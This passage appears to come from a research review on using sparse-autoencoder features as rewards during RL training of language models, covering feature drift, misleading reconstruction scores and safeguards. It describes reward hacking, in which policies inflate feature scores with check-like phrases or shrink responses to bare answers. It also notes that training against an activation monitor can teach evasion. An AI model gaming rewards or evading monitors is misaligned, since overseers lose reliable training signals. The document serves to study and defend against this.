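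In one control on feature selection, Nagilla measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when they form tight, distant clusters. The selected features scored 0.79 after a program compressed them into a two-dimensional map, while the full code scored 0.005. Nagilla had chosen those features because they separated these same solutions, so a high score was almost guaranteed.

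Another control, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases, used none of the language model's activations. It ranked a good solution above a bad one 83% of the time, or 75% on held-out solutions. The phrases most typical of good solutions included "final answer" and "therefore". Formal cues alone, such as length and a boxed answer, did less well, and their result varied a lot between subsets of the data.

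Nagilla also ran the solutions through a published SAE for the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. This SAE was trained on ordinary text and failed to separate the two groups. Even the 50 features that differed most between the groups scored only 0.02 when compressed in the same way. The separation therefore depended on training an SAE on the selected solutions. Nagilla did not train the same SAE on unfiltered solutions from the same source, which would be necessary to find out whether filtering by reward mattered.

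Completeness may not explain everything, since removing digits and answer phrases from the text barely affected the word-counting classifier. The two groups also differed in other ways, perhaps in subject matter or real quality. The SAE was also trained very little, for only 500 steps with a batch size of 16. The warning still applies to any reward learned from such data, because a dense probe trained on the same solutions could pick up the same shortcut. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a dataset of human and AI-written text, where the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They found it through a punctuation feature, but a dense classifier also pointed to punctuation.

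### Where sparsity has helped

The best evidence for sparsity comes from comparisons between unlabelled tokens. SAEPO has to identify similar steps in different rollouts, and sparse features worked better for this than raw activations or a dense autoencoder. The advantage over the dense autoencoder is 1.6 points in a single run on one small model. Testing a few more seeds and a properly tuned dense autoencoder could confirm or eliminate that advantage.

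When developers have labels for the property they want to reward, a dense probe works at least as well as sparse features and doesn't require training or choosing an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues' results clearly support this, and RLFR shows that such probes can keep working when used as a reward. SparseRM is also consistent with this, since a head that used the whole dense activation performed as well as its selected directions.

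The results for CWAC and SAE-FT also give little reason to prefer features for keeping a model close to its earlier state. Features are more useful when a developer wants to restrain one concept and leave others free. Even then, a probe could supply the direction for that concept, and SASFT didn't test this alternative.

None of these experiments shows that sparse rewards are harder to exploit. To test that, researchers would have to train one policy against a sparse reward and another against an equally accurate dense reward, then see which policy's real quality starts to fall first while its score is still rising. Prasad and colleagues argue that their dense probes already limit exploitation, because the probes are much simpler than a full reward model and so have fewer ways to fit the labels wrongly.

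Readability is the one benefit of sparse features that a dense probe can't easily match. SARM's score splits exactly into contributions from features that people can inspect and adjust, whereas a probe's weights apply to numbers with no stable meaning. But a feature's name is only a hypothesis about what it rewards, and a developer should test that hypothesis with the kinds of control that Nagilla used before training on the feature.

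## Do the features stay valid while the model is being trained?

Controls like Nagilla's show what a feature responds to in one version of a model, but alignment training changes the model. The updated model may represent concepts differently, so that an SAE trained on the earlier version decodes its activations incorrectly. Even if the SAE still decodes them correctly, a feature can stop occurring alongside the behaviour it accompanied before training.

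### How a frozen SAE misreads a changed model

An SAE's encoder has fixed directions and thresholds. Suppose a feature has the direction $(1, 0)$ and a threshold of 1.5, and the model represents a concept at strength 2 along that direction. The encoder computes 2, so the feature is active. Training then rotates the concept's direction to $(0.6, 0.8)$ but leaves its strength at 2. The encoder now computes $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$, which is below the threshold, so the feature is off even though the model still represents the concept.

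Training can also make a feature activate on tokens that didn't activate it before. If training adds 1.0 along $(1, 0)$ to every activation, a token that used to measure 0.8 now measures 1.8 and activates the feature. A concept that is new to the model has no feature, so it ends up in the reconstruction error or activates unrelated features.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) tracks a Gemma 3 model with SAEs and argues that, because the SAEs are frozen, any change in the features must reflect a change in the model. That is correct, but the change doesn't have to involve the concept in the feature's label.

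FPO starts with such a mismatch because its SAEs come from the pretrained Gemma 2 models, while its reference model has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The policy and the reference model share the same encoder, so any encoding error that is the same for both cancels out. The constraint doesn't cover concepts that the SAE fails to capture in either model.

The closest evidence on this kind of transfer comes from Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. *DLM-Scope* (2026) inserted SAEs trained on the base model into the instruction-tuned version. At five layers from 1 to 23, the base-model SAEs worked about as well as SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the two kinds of SAE had clearly different effects on the model's loss. FPO constrains the last layer,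 so if ordinary language models behave the same way, it applies its SAE where transfer is least reliable.

How well an SAE fits a changed model depends on the type of change as well as its size. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied published SAEs to models after setting some of their weights to zero. For Gemma 2 2B, the SAE left 26.7% of the variance unexplained in the original model. With 30% of the weights removed, it left 28.3% unexplained under one selection method and 36.9% under another, which removed the smallest weights. On Gemma 3 1B, removing the smallest half of the weights reduced the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5. Pruning is a cruder change than alignment training, but these results show that features can stop activating even when no one has trained the model to drop a behaviour.

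### Before and after reinforcement learning

Zhao and colleagues checked their frozen SAE on Qwen3-1.7B before and after 250 steps of SAEPO. They gave both versions of the model the same mathematics and programming rollouts, so any difference came from the model, not the text. They measured the cosine similarity between each activation and its reconstruction. They also counted how many of the original model's 1,000 most frequently active features were still in the top 1,000 after training.

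A cosine similarity of $c$ means that the reconstruction misses at least $1 - c^2$ of the activation's squared length. The table includes this value, calculated from the average cosines:

| Text and algorithm | Cosine before | Cosine after | Missing part before | Missing part after | Features still in the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, GRPO | 0.957 | 0.932 | 8.4% | 13.1% | 94.3% |
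| Mathematics, GSPO | 0.957 | 0.940 | 8.4% | 11.6% | 94.8% |
| Programming, GRPO | 0.952 | 0.945 | 9.4% | 10.7% | 96.6% |
| Programming, GSPO | 0.952 | 0.949 | 9.4% | 9.9% | 97.1% |

The SAE still fits the trained model fairly well. But in the worst case, the part it fails to reconstruct grew by more than half, which is easy to overlook because cosine similarity dropped only slightly.

The overlap of 94.3% to 97.1% is reassuring only for common features. It covers the 1,000 most frequently active of the SAE's 65,536 features, which are unlikely to include those for rare behaviours. A feature can also stay in the top 1,000 while responding to different tokens, because the ranking depends only on how often it is active.

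Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the test on their two larger models. The SAEs for those models were less accurate from the start, with cosines of 0.80 and 0.85 on mathematics, so they missed roughly a third of the squared length. SAEPO still improved accuracy on both models, perhaps because a consistent error affects correct and wrong rollouts alike.

### Following features through training

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed features through a whole training run. They saved 13 checkpoints of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct over 600 steps of GRPO on mathematics, trained one TopK SAE on activations from all of them, and used it to encode each checkpoint's activations.

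The set of active features changed gradually. Of the features active in either the first or the last checkpoint, 71.6% were active in both. If the two sets are equally large, about 83% of the original features remained active. The unexplained variance rose only from 52.1% to 53.9%.

These figures describe how the model changed, but they aren't a test of an outdated SAE, because this SAE's training data included activations from the final checkpoint. A developer who trains an SAE before reinforcement learning would not have those activations. The SAE studied here also left more than half of the variance unexplained, so it may have missed much of the change.

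The change was concentrated in a few features and in the late layers. At layer 27, the last layer, the largest change in any feature's average value was more than four times that at layer 6. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) similarly found that supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of features. An average over all features can therefore look stable while the few that matter for the training goal change a lot.

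### A high reconstruction score can hide a poor fit

Reconstruction scores, the obvious check on whether an SAE still fits, can be badly misleading. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few tokens. As a result, most of the variance can lie along a single direction, the first principal component. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this direction contained 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

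An SAE can get a high score by reconstructing that one direction well. If the direction contains a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{share missed elsewhere} \approx \frac{\text{total share missed}}{1 - w}$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. Drift would also barely change this score. If the main direction's share of the variance, $w$, is 99% and the error in the rest doubles from 10% to 20%, total explained variance falls only from 99.9% to 99.8%. Cosine similarity has a related weakness, because a large component shared by all activations keeps it high.

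Massive activations also distort the choice of features. An SAE can build the main direction from many different combinations of features, and each training run produces a different one. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the language model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in an SAE trained from another seed. A developer who used this ranking to select features for a reward could end up with features specific to one training run.

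Delisle and Tan offer two remedies. One is to remove the main direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recur across seeds from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The other works on an existing SAE and ranks only the features that do not overlap with the main direction. On Pythia-1.4B, this raised the success rate of a steering test on grammar from 0% to 31.9%.

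The problem varies between the open suites. Gemma 2 is much less affected than most models, and for the original Gemma Scope the error outside the main direction is close to the total error. For *Qwen-Scope*, the error outside the main direction is typically almost 100 times the total error if extreme activations are included, but the two are nearly equal once those activations are filtered out.

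### When the feature rises and the behaviour does not

An accurate SAE can still provide a poor reward. Suppose a developer wants a model to check its calculations and rewards a feature that is active in 100 of 1,000 responses. Of those 100, 90 contain a real check. After training, the feature is active in 800 responses, but only 120 of those contain a real check. The reward has risen eightfold while real checks have risen by only a third, because the model has learned to write phrases that sound like checking.

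This is over-optimisation of a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. The feature was a good indicator for the policy's earlier responses, but rewarding it changed what the policy writes. Beigi and colleagues conjecture that reward hacking is generally a failure of this kind, in which the policy exploits misleading cues in the reward model instead of improving its answers.

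No published experiment appears to have rewarded a single SAE feature over a long run and recorded when the behaviour stopped following it. Du and colleagues provide indirect evidence that a feature can diverge from the behaviour it is taken to represent. They looked for features whose average value rose along with the reward during training. One of the strongest, with a correlation of 0.93, responds to paragraph breaks, so a developer who rewarded it as a sign of good reasoning would actually be rewarding layout.

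Raising features may not produce a behaviour, even when the model needs those features for it. Du and colleagues identified a set of features involved in arithmetic and found that removing them from the trained model reduced its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%. But when they held the same features at high values in the original model, accuracy rose by only 6 points, compared with about 34 points from reinforcement learning. This experiment used steering rather than training, so a policy that learned to raise these features might gain more.

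There is also a more general risk, which is that training against an activation monitor can teach a model to evade it.

### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

Five safeguards could help against an outdated SAE, over-optimisation or both. The evidence for them is uneven:

| Safeguard | Closest test | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Read rewards from a frozen model | RLFR, with dense probes | Gemma 3 12B, 360 training steps |
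| Leave the outcome reward unchanged | SAEPO | Three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters |
| Give the features less weight | SAEPO with four weights | Qwen3-1.7B, one run per weight |
| Check behaviour on held-out prompts | Du and colleagues, with an ordinary outcome reward | One heavily trained run |
| Refit the SAE | No test during feature-based training | – |

RLFR, the method that rewards a policy for correcting its false claims, runs its reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the probes keep reading the same model they were trained on. The policy can affect its reward only through the text it writes. But that text changes during training, so the probes may have to score responses unlike those in their training data, and the policy can still learn to write text that scores well for the wrong reasons.

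Prasad and colleagues tested whether the reward probes would also work on the trained policy's own activations. They used the probes to choose among 32 responses to each suspicious claim, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. The share of claims that the policy successfully corrected or retracted was essentially the same in both cases. The test used one training seed and did not show what would have happened if the rewards had come from the policy's own activations throughout training. Prasad and colleagues say more optimisation might still defeat their safeguard.

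SAE-based rewards could use activations from the frozen reference model instead of the policy. This would take little extra compute, because GRPO with a KL penalty already runs the reference model on every rollout. SAEPO uses the policy's activations, and Zhao and colleagues did not test this alternative. It would not work for methods such as FPO, SASFT and CWAC, because they are meant to constrain the activations of the model being trained.

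SAEPO protects against this differently, by leaving the check of the final answer unchanged and scoring features relative to the other rollouts in the group. If the policy began adding calculation words to every response, correct and wrong rollouts would soon contain them equally often. The words would then no longer raise the feature score, whereas a fixed bonus for a calculation feature would keep rewarding them.

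The feature score can do harm even if the answer check is unchanged. Zhao and colleagues prove that the features add two terms to the update, one that raises success rates and one that is error, both multiplied by the weight $\alpha$. They do not claim that the error is always small. Of the four weights they tried, $\alpha = 2$ worked best, but doubling it removed nearly all of the gain over plain GRPO. That drop could be due to over-optimisation or to a noisy signal that outweighed the answer check.

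Testing only on held-out prompts can miss a problem that occurs only in training. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the average response to training prompts shrank from 205 to 9 tokens while the reward stayed high. This drop revealed that the policy had learned to give a bare answer. The same checkpoints still wrote solutions of normal length on held-out prompts from GSM8K and MATH-500, which showed that the model had not lost its general ability.

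Limited evidence suggests that refitting an outdated SAE to the changed model may not make it more useful. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs trained on fine-tuned models reconstructed activations better and with fewer active features than SAEs for the base model, but the base model's SAEs were far better at detecting AI-generated text. Refitting can also change what each feature represents, so a developer would have to check the labels again before continuing to reward or penalise features. It doesn't address over-optimisation either, because a feature that the policy has learned to inflate will still be inflated in a more accurate SAE.

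Training the SAE on the policy's text may help more than updating it for each new checkpoint. SAEPO did somewhat better with the SAE trained on the original policy's rollouts than with the one trained on web text, although both stayed frozen during reinforcement learning.

### What to measure during a run

Harmless training can also change the activations substantially, so a large change is not in itself a warning sign. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on data that sometimes made them give harmful answers on unrelated topics. In two of the models, training on matched harmless data moved the activations 65% and 72% as far as training on the harmful data did.

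Measuring the change along several chosen directions missed fewer dangerous checkpoints than measuring its overall size. Nghiem and colleagues defined seven directions in the original model, for traits such as honesty and power-seeking, and trained a classifier on the shifts along them. The classifier missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. Detection based only on the size of the shift missed 24.0%, and detection based on SAE features missed 31.8% to 41.9%. That SAE had only 256 features, far fewer than a normal one, so the result is weak evidence about the large published suites. The seven-direction classifier missed about a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints when training updated all the model's parameters instead of small added matrices, so a new training method may require recalibration.

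For individual features, *From Weights to Features* (2026) measures the average absolute change from the base model on the same text:

$$\text{drift}_i = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f_i(\theta) - f_i(\theta_0)\big|$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the original parameters and $\theta$ the current ones. If a feature rises by 1 on half of the tokens and falls by 1 on the other half, its average value does not change, but this drift is 1.

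A developer could take the following measurements at regular checkpoints:

| Measurement | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error on a fixed set of texts, without the dominant direction | Whether the SAE still fits the changed model |
| The same error on new rollouts | Whether the policy now writes text that the SAE handles poorly |
| Drift of each rewarded or penalised feature on the fixed texts | Whether a feature has changed its response to the same input |
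| Feature values next to independent ratings of the behaviour | Over-optimisation, if the feature rises and the ratings do not |
| Scores from the frozen model and from the policy on the same responses | Whether changes inside the policy have altered the reward signal |
| Response length and accuracy on training and held-out prompts | Shortcuts that the policy uses only in training, and loss of general ability |
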